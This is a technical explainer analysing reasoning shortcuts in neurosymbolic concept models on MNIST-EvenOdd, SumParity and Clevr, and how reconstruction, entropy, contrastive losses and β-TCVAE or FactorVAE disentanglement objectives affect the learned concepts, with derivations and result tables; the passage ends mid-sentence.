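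This result depends on the decoder's design. In the 2023 experiments, the decoder rebuilt both digits as one wide picture. Proposition 6 then only requires different pairs of digits to remain different, which allows two more maps. One reads the odd digits correctly and uses the row with t = 2, in which both 0 and 8 become 4. The decoder can still distinguish them by the other digit in the pair. A 0 occurs only with a 6, which becomes 2, while an 8 occurs only with a 2 or a 4, which become 6 and 8 respectively. The other map reads the even digits as in the row with t = 1 and maps both 3 and 5 to 4. An engineer who wants individual digits to stay distinct should therefore have the decoder rebuild each image from its own concept and style code.

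### The entropy penalty

Marconato and colleagues tested reconstruction together with another loss that needs no annotation, which earlier work on DeepProbLog had found to improve concepts. It penalises a model for using some concept values much more often than others:

1 − (1/k) Σ H(cᵢ).

Here k is the number of concepts, and H(cᵢ) is the entropy of the average prediction for concept i over the data, scaled so that a uniform distribution gives 1. The penalty is zero if the model uses every value of each concept equally often. Individual predictions can still be certain. For example, a digit classifier can be sure about each image and output each digit a tenth of the time.

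On MNIST-EvenOdd, this penalty counteracts collapse. If all 16 pairs are equally common, the correct reading has a penalty of about 0.02, because some digits are slightly more frequent than others. A reading that uses only the values 3, 5 and 7 has a penalty of about 0.53. Merging two digits always lowers the entropy, so among the 36 label-consistent maps, the one-to-one maps have the smallest penalty. These are again the identity and the swap, and they have the same penalty because renaming the digits doesn't change how evenly the model uses them.

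In other tasks the entropy penalty is weaker than reconstruction, because it is computed separately for each concept. For XOR, an unrestricted extractor could map every combination with label 0 to 000 and every combination with label 1 to 111. Each bit is then on half the time, so the penalty is zero, even though the model uses only two of the eight combinations. Reconstruction from these concepts would fail badly.

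The penalty can also push in the wrong direction when the true concepts are unbalanced. For a yes-or-no concept, it is lowest when the output is on in half the frames, but several concepts in BDD-OIA occur in fewer than 200 of its more than 20,000 annotated frames. Marconato and colleagues nevertheless found that adding the penalty to DeepProbLog on this dataset raised the concept F1 score from 39.4 to 48.1. When the model also had concept labels, the penalty added only 1.2 points. They did not report testing reconstruction on these driving scenes.

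### What happened in training

Marconato and colleagues tested every combination of reconstruction, the entropy penalty and concept labels on MNIST-EvenOdd, using 6,720 training examples, 960 test examples and ten runs per setting. Each model used a single classifier for both digits. The concept labels covered only the digits 4 and 9, which in theory is enough to leave only the correct solution of the equations. The table gives average F1 scores on the test set, first for the sums and then for the digits.

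| Added to the label loss | DeepProbLog: sums / digits | Semantic loss: sums / digits | Logic Tensor Networks: sums / digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
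| Reconstruction and concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Reconstruction alone left the digit score at practically zero in all three systems. This is consistent with the swap, which gets every digit wrong, but the derivation also allows the identity, under which the digits are correct. If training had reached the joint optimum and landed on either map by chance, some of the thirty runs should have had correct digits.

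The scores for the sums suggest that DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks did not reach an optimum. Both the identity and the swap would give nearly perfect sums, but adding reconstruction lowered the score from 85.1 to 79.8 in one system and from 98.1 to 76.3 in the other. The authors conclude that reconstruction interfered with the label objective in both. The counts cover only optima, so a run that stops elsewhere can have concepts that no count includes.

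The confusion matrices show how often the model reads each digit as each value. With no added loss, the best runs of DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three digit values. Only two of the 36 label-consistent maps use so few, one with 3, 5 and 7 and the other with 2, 4 and 6. Training seems to have favored the solutions with the fewest values, which are the ones that reconstruction is supposed to prevent.

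Yet DeepProbLog still used only three values when the researchers added reconstruction together with either entropy or concept labels. Three values cannot distinguish ten digits, so either the decoder reconstructed the images poorly or the style code carried the digits' identities. The decoder took 40 numbers as input. Two digits with ten possible values each account for 20, which would leave 20 for style, far more than needed to identify two digits. The published results don't include reconstruction errors, so we can't tell which happened.

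Failure to reach the optimum also explains the row for concept labels. The equations have a unique solution, but the average digit scores were only 0.1, 21.5 and 0.2. DeepProbLog didn't even get the labelled 4s and 9s right. In Logic Tensor Networks, the concept labels interfered with the original objective so much that the researchers reduced the labels' weight to 0.01. Counting the remaining maps and finding only one therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

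Using all three additions raised the digit score to 96.2 for DeepProbLog and 98.5 for Logic Tensor Networks. Reconstruction didn't improve the Logic Tensor Networks score, which was 98.6 without it. For DeepProbLog, it raised the average from 88.0 to 96.2 and reduced the standard deviation across runs from 6.3 to 0.2. The table allows twelve comparisons, four per system, between a setting with reconstruction and the same setting without it. The only clear improvements in the digits are this one and the rise from 21.5 to 61.5 for the semantic loss with concept labels. Concept labels were present both times, which fits the theory in one respect, because the model needs some information to identify the right one-to-one map.

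The semantic loss scored only 47.2 with all three additions, less than the 61.5 it reached without entropy, although the results varied widely between runs. Its scores for the sums were above 99 throughout, but they are even weaker evidence about the digits than in the other systems. The implementation predicted the sum with a separate neural layer on top of the digit scores, and used the addition rule only as a penalty during training. This layer can learn to predict the right sum even when the digits don't add up to it. Marconato and colleagues suspect that this extra flexibility is why the three additions helped less.

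Their tuning of the models may have contributed to the weak results for reconstruction. They tried six weights between 0.1 and 10 and selected first by the F1 score on validation labels, then by the size of the added loss. If reconstruction makes the labels harder to fit, this procedure tends to select settings where reconstruction has little influence. A researcher repeating the experiment could instead set a minimum label score and then, among the models that reach it, choose the one with the lowest reconstruction error.

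### Costs on larger images

The decoder is needed only during training, so a finished model makes predictions as quickly as before, but training takes more computation. The MNIST decoder in the 2023 experiments had three convolutional layers, whereas reconstructing a street scene takes a much larger network. The number of combinations in the average over concept values also grows quickly as concepts are added. Two digits have 100 combinations, but the 21 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA have about two million, too many to run through a decoder for every image.

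One way around this is to draw a few combinations at random from the extractor's output. Another is to give the decoder the concept probabilities themselves, which makes training easier but creates a new way for information to leak. An output of 0.61 could stand for one kind of scene and 0.64 for another, although both count as "yes". Testing the decoder with probabilities rounded to 0 or 1 would show whether it depends on such differences.

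Complex scenes make it harder to keep style and concepts separate. A dashcam image contains buildings, weather, shadows and parked cars, most of which are not in the concept list. If the decoder has to reconstruct all of this, the style code must be large, and a large code can easily encode the traffic lights and pedestrians too. Marconato and colleagues warn that minimising the reconstruction loss can be difficult for complex inputs.

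Small objects are a further problem, since a pixel loss weights concepts by the area they cover. For example, a traffic light that takes up 10 by 10 pixels in a 1280 by 720 frame covers about 0.01% of the image. If a decoder always draws the light green, a slightly better drawing of the road can outweigh the error in that area. In an MNIST image, the digit is practically the only thing to draw, so success on MNIST would be weak evidence that the method works on street scenes.

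If a detector or a person can locate the objects, an engineer can reduce this imbalance by cropping the image around each one or by giving some regions more weight. Another option is to reconstruct features instead of pixels. The 2023 experiments on BDD-OIA already used a pretrained network to turn each frame into 2,048 numbers, and a decoder for those would be much smaller than one for the whole image. However, reconstructing features could only help with concepts that the features represent clearly, and the decoder's output would be harder to interpret.

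With a pixel decoder and a clean style code, the engineer can easily check the learned concepts by fixing a style code, setting the concept to each digit from 0 to 9 in turn, and looking at the ten pictures. If the model has learned the even-odd swap, setting the concept to 3 produces a picture of an 8.

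## Adding a reconstruction loss when the inference layer is learned

When a model learns its own inference layer, the extractor can consistently label 3s as 8s without harm if the layer learns to treat the label 8 as a 3. In theory, this makes a reconstruction loss more useful than with a fixed rule, because the errors the loss can't remove may all be harmless renamings. In the published experiments, however, adding a reconstruction loss did not improve the concepts.

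### Joint reasoning shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues' main example is MNIST-SumParity. The model receives two images of digits and has to predict whether their sum is odd. It also has to learn the parity rule, as a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of digit values.

A table with only four entries is enough if the extractor outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, since the sum is odd exactly when the two values differ. This model predicts the right label for all hundred pairs. But it assigns the same value to the digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and renaming the values cannot separate them. The model therefore lacks the intended semantics, and its extractor and layer together form a joint reasoning shortcut.

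In other joint shortcuts, only the inference layer is wrong. For example, if some digit pairs never occur in training, the extractor can classify every digit correctly while the layer learns a rule that fails on the missing pairs. The extractor and the layer can also both be wrong.

The number of deterministic joint shortcuts is

Σ over (α, β) of 1[β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the support] − C,

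where C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. A concept with n possible values allows n! renamings, and concepts with equally many values can also trade places. So C is the product of these factorials, times m! for each group of m concepts that have the same number of values. For two digits, C = 10! × 10! × 2! ≈ 2.6 × 10¹³ if the extractor can rename the digits differently in each position. With a fixed rule, the sum covers only one layer and C is 1, which gives the count of ordinary shortcuts.

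Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small version of SumParity that has 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones. The numbers fit four digits, 0 to 3, although their main text gives the range as 0 to 4. To get 64, one classifier must read both images, and the model must be allowed to exchange its two outputs. With the parity rule fixed, the classifier must either preserve every digit's parity or flip every digit's parity, which leaves two possible values for each digit. That gives 2 × 2⁴ = 32 maps, or 64 with the exchange. One of the 64 is the identity, so only 63 are shortcuts.

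With a learned layer, the classifier only has to avoid giving an even and an odd digit the same value. Of the 256 possible maps on four digits, 84 satisfy this: 12 use two values, 48 use three and 24 use all four. A map with two values uses only four of the table's 16 entries, so the other 12 can contain anything, and 2¹² = 4,096 different layers fit. A map with three values leaves seven entries free, which allows 128 layers, and a map with four values allows one. Altogether there are

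2 × (12 × 4,096 + 48 × 128 + 24) = 110,640

pairs, of which 48 have the intended semantics.

Most of the difference between 64 and 100,000 therefore comes from table entries that the model never uses. These entries can't affect a prediction when every digit pair occurs in training. Bortolotti and colleagues also give a count that treats layers as identical if they differ only in such entries. Some of their figures below are estimates from an approximate model counter.

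| Number of digits | Shortcuts, rule fixed | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | about 111,000 | about 127 (exactly 120 by hand) |
| 6 | about 2,980 | about 4.5 × 10¹¹ | about 17,400 |
| 8 | about 262,000 | about 5.4 × 10²⁰ | about 4.2 million |

The last column better indicates how many wrong sets of concepts the labels allow. Learning the inference layer still makes the problem worse, by a factor of about 16 for eight digits.

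### What reconstruction should achieve

The next case uses all ten digits, one classifier for both images, no exchange of outputs, and every digit pair in the training data. As in the last section, we assume that the reconstruction loss reaches its optimum and that concepts and style stay separate, so different digits must have different values.

| | Parity rule fixed | Layer learned |
|---|---|---|
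| Digit maps that can fit the labels | 19,531,250 | 833,763,690 |
| One-to-one maps among them | 28,800 | 3,628,800 |
| One-to-one maps that count as shortcuts | 28,799 | 0 |

With the rule fixed, a map must either preserve the parity of every digit or flip it for every digit, and in both cases each digit can go to any of five values. This gives 2 × 5¹⁰ maps, of which 2 × (5!)² are one-to-one. With a learned layer, any map fits if it never sends an even digit and an odd digit to the same value, and this includes all 10! renamings of the ten digits.

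The zero in the last row follows from the paper's definition of intended semantics, though it does not appear in the paper. The definition allows the extractor to reorder and rename concepts as long as the inference layer undoes both changes.

If the digit map a is one-to-one, the extractor meets the definition with the two positions left in order and a as the renaming in both, because the classifier applies a to each image separately. Exactly one pair of true digits, a⁻¹(c₁) and a⁻¹(c₂), leads to each of the 100 entries (c₁, c₂) in the layer's table, and every such pair occurs in training. A layer that fits the labels must therefore give each entry the correct label for its pair, as the definition requires.

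The same holds for soft outputs. If an image of a 2 and an image of a 6 both had some probability of the value 4, a 4 would not determine which digit the decoder should draw. At the optimum, no value can have positive probability for two different digits, so with ten digits and ten values, each digit gets exactly one value.

Withholding the correct rule from a model removes 28,799 shortcuts only because it changes what counts as a shortcut. With or without the rule, the model has sorted the images into the right ten groups, and someone still has to find out which digit each group represents. One labelled image for each of nine digits would be enough, because the remaining group must be the tenth digit.

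The derivation depends on each image containing a single concept. In the earlier XOR task, where the extractor can mix concepts, reconstruction reduces the 11,457,152 pairs that fit the labels to 8! = 40,320, one for each permutation of the eight combinations of bits. Only 48 of these pairs have the intended semantics. The inference layer can undo any permutation, so fitting the labels doesn't rule out permutations that mix the bits.

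Even with one concept per image, the assumption about style matters more when the inference layer is learned. The SumParity labels can separate even digits from odd ones, but not a 2 from an 8. An extractor could divide the images of even digits into five groups by slant or thickness and still predict every label. If the style code then described the digit's shape, the decoder could also reconstruct the images. Dividing the even digits correctly therefore depends entirely on the assumption that the concepts contain no style.

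### Results without extra losses

Bortolotti and colleagues trained six kinds of model on labels alone, with five random seeds each. DeepProbLog was given the correct rule, and the other five had to learn a rule. The concept bottleneck model had a weight for each combination of two predicted digits, because a plain linear layer can't represent the digit tasks. Deep Symbolic Learning (DSL) learns a truth table and reasons with fuzzy logic. One variant of DSL uses probabilities instead, and another combines one learned table with an ensemble of concept extractors, following a method called BEARS. The sixth model was a self-explaining neural network (SENN), which includes a reconstruction loss. All six applied the same digit classifier to each image separately.

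Since the learned values have no fixed names, the researchers matched them to the true digits before computing the concept score. They tested the inference layer by using the same matching to translate the true digits into learned values, feeding it those values, and checking its labels. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 1 and concept collapse, measured as the share of digit values that the extractor never outputs.

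| Model | MNIST-Add: labels / concepts / layer | MNIST-SumParity: labels / concepts / layer | Collapse on SumParity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.98 / 0.99 / – | 0.99 / 0.43 / – | 0.36 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.54 | 0.66 |
| DSL | 0.96 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.07 / 0.52 | 0.80 |
| DSL with probabilities | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.07 / 0.50 | 0.80 |
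| DSL with an ensemble | 0.76 / 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.30 / 0.36 | 0.22 |
| SENN | 0.97 / 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.01 |

MNIST-Add has no joint shortcuts when the training data contain every pair of digits. If the classifier gave 2 and 5 the same value, the inference layer would have to output both 2 + 0 and 5 + 0 for the same input. The labels alone therefore force the map to be one-to-one, whereas in SumParity reconstruction would have to do this. The good scores on MNIST-Add support the second half of the derivation, which says that a one-to-one map and a full set of digit pairs lead to the right layer.

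However, the task was not trivial to optimise. The bottleneck model in the table also had a small entropy term that encourages it to use all digit values. Without this term, its label score was still 0.98, but its concept score dropped from 0.99 to 0.74 and its layer score from 1.00 to 0.37. An engineer looking only at label scores would have seen no difference, even though the theory guarantees correct concepts for any model that reaches the optimum.

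The guarantee also requires extremality, which a learned linear layer may not satisfy. For a bottleneck model trained for 150 epochs on MNIST-Add, Bortolotti and colleagues found that 95% of the pairs of combinations with different labels met the condition, and the rest missed it by at most 0.0014 in probability. These violations seem too small to explain the bad concepts.

On SumParity, both truth-table versions of DSL without an ensemble had a collapse of 0.80, so they used only two of the ten values. Their concept score of 0.07 is what one would expect from a model that has learned only parity. After matching, one even digit and one odd digit count as correct, each with a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.2, for an F1 score of one third. The other eight digits score zero, so the average is 0.067. Their layer scores are close to chance, which makes sense because training used only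 four entries of the table, and pairs of true digits mostly select the other 96.

The third task used Clevr, a dataset of rendered 3D scenes. Each image contained two to four objects, each with a shape, colour, material and size. The label was one of three classes. For instance, an image belonged to the first class if it contained a large cube and a large cylinder. A detector located the objects, and the models then processed each one separately.

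| Model | Labels | Concepts | Collapse | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 | – |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| DSL with probabilities | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

The rules provide little training signal for most of the concepts. Only two of the eight colours, blue and yellow, occur in any rule, so a model can merge the other six without getting a label wrong. The layer scores come from 100 random combinations of concepts, many of them unlike the training scenes, and would probably be higher on combinations similar to those scenes.

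Resolving the ambiguity through reconstruction would be harder on Clevr than on SumParity. Cropping each object prevents the extractor from mixing up two objects, but it can still mix an object's colour with its shape. There are 8 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 possible combinations of an object's properties, and 96! ≈ 10¹⁵⁰ one-to-one maps between them, of which fewer than two million keep the four properties separate. A sufficiently flexible layer could undo any one-to-one map, so even a perfect reconstruction would not establish that one output means colour and another means shape.

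### Results with reconstruction, entropy and contrastive learning

Bortolotti and colleagues then added reconstruction, the entropy penalty and contrastive learning, separately and together, to the concept bottleneck model on SumParity. They also varied the amount of concept labels and of training examples for the layer. Concept labels improved the concepts. None of the three losses improved the concept or layer scores, alone or combined, but contrastive learning consistently reduced collapse.

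A possible explanation for the failure of the entropy penalty is that it can be zero even when the extractor does not distinguish between digits. If all digits are equally common, a deterministic extractor can reach zero penalty only by giving each digit its own value. But a probabilistic extractor can spread every even digit over five values, with a probability of 0.2 each, and every odd digit over the other five in the same way. Each value is then equally common overall, so the penalty is zero, and the layer can still compute the parity. The outputs for a 2 and an 8 are identical, however, which a reconstruction loss would penalise.

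Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise an altered copy of an image among altered copies of other images. Let pᵢ be the predicted concept distribution for image i, and qⱼ the one for an altered copy of image j. The loss for image i, called InfoNCE, is

−log [ exp(s(pᵢ, qᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(pᵢ, qⱼ)/τ) ],

where s measures similarity, τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes degrees of similarity, and the sum runs over the batch. The loss is low if image i resembles its own copy much more than it resembles the others. Bortolotti and colleagues made the copies by cropping and resizing the images, changing their colours and blurring them.

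This works against collapse because a model that uses few values gives many images the same one. Suppose a batch contains 128 single digits and the extractor outputs only "even" or "odd". About 64 copies then match each image equally well, and the loss can't fall below log 64 ≈ 4.2. If the extractor uses all ten values equally often, the limit drops to log 12.8 ≈ 2.5. The method needs no decoder. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues describe it as much easier to optimise than reconstruction, but without a formal guarantee that it removes shortcuts.

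A model can satisfy the contrastive loss without learning the digits, since the loss treats two different images of a 7 as just as different as a 7 and a 3. Sorting the odd digits by slant would reduce it as well as sorting them by value, if the altered copies keep their slant. This would explain how contrastive learning reduced collapse on SumParity without improving the concept score. If the extractor had used ten values and given every digit a single one, the map would have been one-to-one and the matching would have produced a concept score near 1. It must therefore have given different values to different images of the same digit, or used some values only rarely. (The collapse measure counts a value as used even if it occurs once.)

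The choice of alterations also determines what the concepts can contain. Marconato and colleagues warn that alterations must preserve the meaning of the image, which rotating a digit may not do. On Clevr, changing an image's colours could teach the extractor to ignore colour, which is one of the four concepts and determines membership of the third class. The published Clevr experiment with extra losses tested only contrastive learning, with results similar to those on SumParity, so it provides no evidence about reconstruction on more complex images.

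### Self-explaining neural networks

SENN seems at first to contradict the negative result for reconstruction. It was the only model trained with a decoder in the first set of experiments, and its collapse on SumParity was 0.01. It also had the highest concept score on that task, 0.49, compared with 0.43 for DeepProbLog with the correct rule.

However, SENN's inference layer uses relevance scores that can change from image to image. One network outputs the concept probabilities, another outputs a score for each concept, and SENN predicts the label from the sum of the probabilities multiplied by their scores. If the second network gives every concept the same score, the result depends only on that score, because the probabilities always add up to the same total. The second network can then predict the parity by itself, whatever the concepts are. SENN is therefore not a concept-based model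 under the definition used for the other models, in which the label depends on the concepts alone.

In their main text, Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low collapse to this more flexible inference, not to reconstruction, because reconstruction had no effect on the bottleneck model. In an appendix caption, they suggest that both may have contributed. The second explanation seems more plausible because when the labels don't constrain the concepts, nothing encourages the extractor to reduce digits to parity, and even a weak reconstruction loss could then shape the concepts. SENN also used a reconstruction weight of 0.1, compared with 0.01 in the bottleneck experiments, though the same weight can have different effects in different models. Training SENN without the decoder would distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

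The concepts were poor despite low collapse. A classifier that used all ten values and gave each digit a single value would have scored close to 1, so SENN's extractor must often have given different values to images of the same digit. The bottleneck model had a similar problem on the driving dataset BDD-OIA, with a collapse of only 0.06 but a concept score of 0.43. Its label score there was 0.62, so it was far from an optimum.

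### Why reconstruction may have failed

The SumParity experiment met two conditions of the derivation, since the training data contained all digit pairs and the model processed each image separately. So either training did not reach the optimum or the model did not keep concepts and style separate.

The reconstruction error would help to distinguish these explanations, as with the collapsed models on MNIST-EvenOdd. A high error would point to poor optimisation, and a low one to the style code. Bortolotti and colleagues report neither the error nor a test with exchanged style codes, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is correct.

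Poor optimisation is plausible because the reconstruction weight was so low. The paper lists weights from 0.1 to 10 for its search but reports 0.01 for SumParity, outside that range. Whether 0.01 is negligible depends on whether the loss sums or averages the pixel errors. A pair of MNIST images has 1,568 pixels, so the summed loss is 1,568 times larger than the averaged one. The researchers also kept only the runs with the best label scores, which may have favoured a small weight, as in the MNIST-EvenOdd experiments.

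Bortolotti and colleagues emphasise simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions even when more complex ones fit equally well. The collapse scores support this. Of the 833,763,690 digit maps that can fit the SumParity labels with some layer, only 90 use just two values, yet two kinds of model apparently learned one of these 90 with every seed. DeepProbLog, which was given the rule, collapsed much less. Its score of 0.36 is close to the 0.33 expected from a map chosen at random among those that fit the fixed rule.

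Part of this bias may arise because more inference layers are compatible with a collapsed digit map. A map with two values leaves 96 of the 100 table entries unused, so 2⁹⁶ layers fit it, whereas only one layer fits a one-to-one map. Of all the map and layer pairs that fit the labels, 99% use four digit values or fewer. Training doesn't sample these pairs at random, but it can end up with collapsed concepts in far more ways than the number of digit maps suggests. The experiments measured the collapse but not its cause, so they don't show whether simplicity or the number of compatible layers matters more.

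Leakage through the style code would produce the same scores. Once the extractor has reduced the digits to their parity, the missing information is easier to put in the style code than in the concepts, because putting it in the concepts would mean relearning both the extractor and the inference layer's table while keeping the labels correct.

The order of training might therefore matter. When the researchers used concept labels, they trained the extractor on those first and added the label loss later, because learning both at once was difficult. An engineer could likewise start with reconstruction, using a small style code, so that the concepts have to distinguish the digits before the label loss can reduce them to parity. The researchers don't report trying this, and an extractor trained without labels may just as well group images by handwriting.

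## How beta-TCVAE and InfoGAN look for separate factors

As the XOR task showed, a reconstruction loss doesn't favour a code that stores each concept separately over one that mixes them. Disentanglement methods add a preference for separate variables without using labels. β-TCVAE favours statistically independent variables, while InfoGAN favours variables that a second network can recover from a generated image. Neither preference guarantees that the variables match the intended concepts, but both can be added to the training of an extractor.

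### The variational autoencoder

β-TCVAE is a modified variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It has no separate outputs for concepts and style, so in this section z stands for the whole code.

For each image x, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every latent variable zⱼ. During training, the model then samples zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ, where εⱼ is standard normal noise. Since the randomness comes only from εⱼ, gradients can pass through μⱼ and σⱼ to the encoder. The decoder turns z into a distribution over images, p(x | z).

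The model also has a prior p(z), which treats the latent variables as independent standard normals. Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log probability of each training image averaged over all codes that the prior could produce. That average is too expensive to compute, so training maximises a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for the image. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log q − log p under q, and is zero only when q and p are the same.

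The first term is the reconstruction loss from the earlier sections with its sign reversed. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, which for normal distributions equals

½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²).

A latent variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds no penalty to the loss, but it contains no information about the image. A variable with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds a penalty of about 3.8. The encoder therefore uses a variable only if this improves the decoder's reconstruction by more than the penalty.

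### Beta-VAE and its cost in reconstruction

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced *β-VAE*, which multiplies the second term by a number β greater than 1. They derived it from the problem of reconstructing the input as well as possible while keeping the divergence below a limit, with β as the multiplier for that constraint. They expected the heavier weight to favour separate factors because the variables are independent under the prior.

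In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) explain why this harms reconstruction. Let q(z) be the average of q(z | x) over the dataset, which describes how the codes are distributed overall. The average penalty then splits into two parts:

E[KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The penalty that β multiplies in a β-VAE has two parts. The first is the mutual information between image and code, or how much the code reveals about the image. The second pushes the code's dimensions towards independence across the dataset. A larger β penalises both more heavily, even though the decoder needs the information measured by the first.

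Suppose half the images show a red light, and one latent variable identifies them with certainty. Its mutual information with the image is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69. In an ordinary VAE, this variable is worth using only if it lowers the reconstruction loss by at least 0.69. With β = 4 the threshold is 2.8, and with β = 250, which Higgins and colleagues used for photographs of celebrities, it is 173. They report that a high β can blur the reconstructions and lose factors that change few pixels. The small traffic light in a dashcam frame, which already tends to have little effect on the reconstruction loss, would be among the first factors lost.

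Higgins and colleagues found that the latent variables mix factors when β is either too low or too high. When β is too high, the code has less capacity than the factors require. The best value depends on the dataset and the architecture. They used 4 for simple two-dimensional shapes, 5 for chairs and 20 for rendered faces. *L-VAE* (2025) learns the weight during training instead of relying on a manual search.

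### Splitting the penalty into three parts

In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) split the penalty further, so that β applies only to the dependence between latent variables. They number the training images n = 1, …, N and write q(z | n) for the encoder's distribution for image n. Adding and subtracting log q(z) and the logarithm of the product of the marginals q(zⱼ) gives

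log [q(z | n) / p(z)] = log [q(z | n) / q(z)] + log [q(z) / ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)] + log [∏ⱼ q(zⱼ) / p(z)].

The average of the left side over images and codes is the VAE penalty. On the right, the averages are:

- I(z; n), the index-code mutual information, or how much the code reveals about which training image it came from;
- KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)), the total correlation, which is zero when the latent variables are independent across the dataset;
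- Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)), the dimension-wise divergence, or how far each variable's own distribution is from its prior.

The last average separates into a sum over variables because the prior treats them as independent. β-TCVAE maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − α I(z; n) − β TC(z) − γ Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)),

where TC is the total correlation. Chen and colleagues keep α = γ = 1 and raise only β. The mutual information that the decoder needs therefore costs no more than in an ordinary VAE.

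The stop-or-go task shows the difference. Suppose its four scenes are equally common and each of two latent variables is a clean yes-or-no signal. The table gives the penalties for β = 4, without the dimension-wise part.

| What the two variables encode | Mutual information | Total correlation | β-VAE penalty | β-TCVAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light; pedestrian | 1.39 | 0 | 5.55 | 1.39 |
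| Red light; red light or pedestrian | 1.04 | 0.22 | 5.02 | 1.90 |
| Red light; red light again | 0.69 | 0.69 | 5.55 | 3.47 |
| Nothing; nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

β-VAE charges the same for two separate concepts as for one concept stored twice, because it adds up the information in each variable. Only the reconstruction term can favour the separate concepts. β-TCVAE charges the duplicate more than twice as much. But a code without any information has the lowest penalty under both, which is why Kim and Mnih stress that a low total correlation means little unless the code can still reconstruct the images.

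FactorVAE has the same objective as beta-TCVAE in a different form. It subtracts γ times the total correlation from the ordinary VAE objective, which already contains that term once, so γ = 35 in FactorVAE corresponds to β = 36 in beta-TCVAE. On a dataset of rendered 3D shapes, FactorVAE had a reconstruction error of 3,515, against 3,570 for a β-VAE with a similar disentanglement score. But on 2D shapes, the FactorVAE with the best disentanglement score fitted the data worse overall than the best β-VAE, with log-likelihoods of about −51.9 and −46.1. An ordinary VAE reached −43.3. A heavy penalty on total correlation can therefore still worsen the fit, even when it adds no extra penalty on mutual information.

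Chen and colleagues argue that β-VAE works because of the total correlation penalty. In a preliminary test, they removed the penalty on mutual information by setting α = 0 and found no significant difference. This suggests that the mutual information penalty isn't responsible for β-VAE's success, though they add that the best α probably depends on the dataset. *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls the role of that term controversial. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) discusses a rival explanation, which attributes the effect to the encoder's noise. This noise is independent for each latent variable, and most VAEs use it only because it takes little computation.

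Beta-TCVAE remains in use. *Isolating Nonlinear Independent Sources in fMRI with β-TCVAE Models* (2026) applies it to brain scans with the same weights as the original. *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) applies it to physical simulations and sets α = 0 to preserve the reconstruction. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) uses it as one of the baselines for a newer method.

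### Estimating total correlation

Total correlation is hard to compute because q(z) is an average over the whole dataset. Evaluating q(z) exactly for one code requires the encoder's output for every training image.

Averaging over a random batch instead doesn't work well. Kim and Mnih tried this with codes drawn independently of the batch. The encoder's distributions narrow during training, so with ten latent variables a code rarely lies near the distribution of any image in the batch, and the estimate of q(z) is far too small. Even with batches of 10,000 images, they got negative estimates of the total correlation, which can't be negative.

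Chen and colleagues avoid this by always including the image that produced the code. For a batch of M images, the procedure draws one code z(nᵢ) from each and evaluates it under the encoder's distributions for all M images. The estimate is

E[log q(z)] ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ log [ (1/(NM)) Σⱼ q(z(nᵢ) | nⱼ) ].

A similar formula for each variable separately gives the marginals, and subtracting their logarithms gives the total correlation. This needs no extra network or settings to tune.

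However, the estimate is biased, so its value can differ greatly from the true total correlation. Suppose the code contains no information, so that q(z | n) is the same for every image. The true total correlation is zero. The formula underestimates q(z) and each marginal by a factor of N, so with K latent variables the estimate is (K − 1) log N. For ten variables and the 737,280 images of the 2D shapes dataset, this is about 122. Constant offsets don't affect the gradient, so training can still work. The paper also describes a second estimator, which weights the code's own image and the others according to their share of the dataset. It gives the correct value of zero in this example and performed about as well as the first in preliminary experiments.

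FactorVAE estimates the total correlation with a discriminator, a small network that classifies codes. One set of codes comes directly from the encoder. To make the other set, the program shuffles each latent variable separately across a batch, which breaks any dependence between variables but preserves their individual distributions. If D(z) is the discriminator's probability that a code is unshuffled, then

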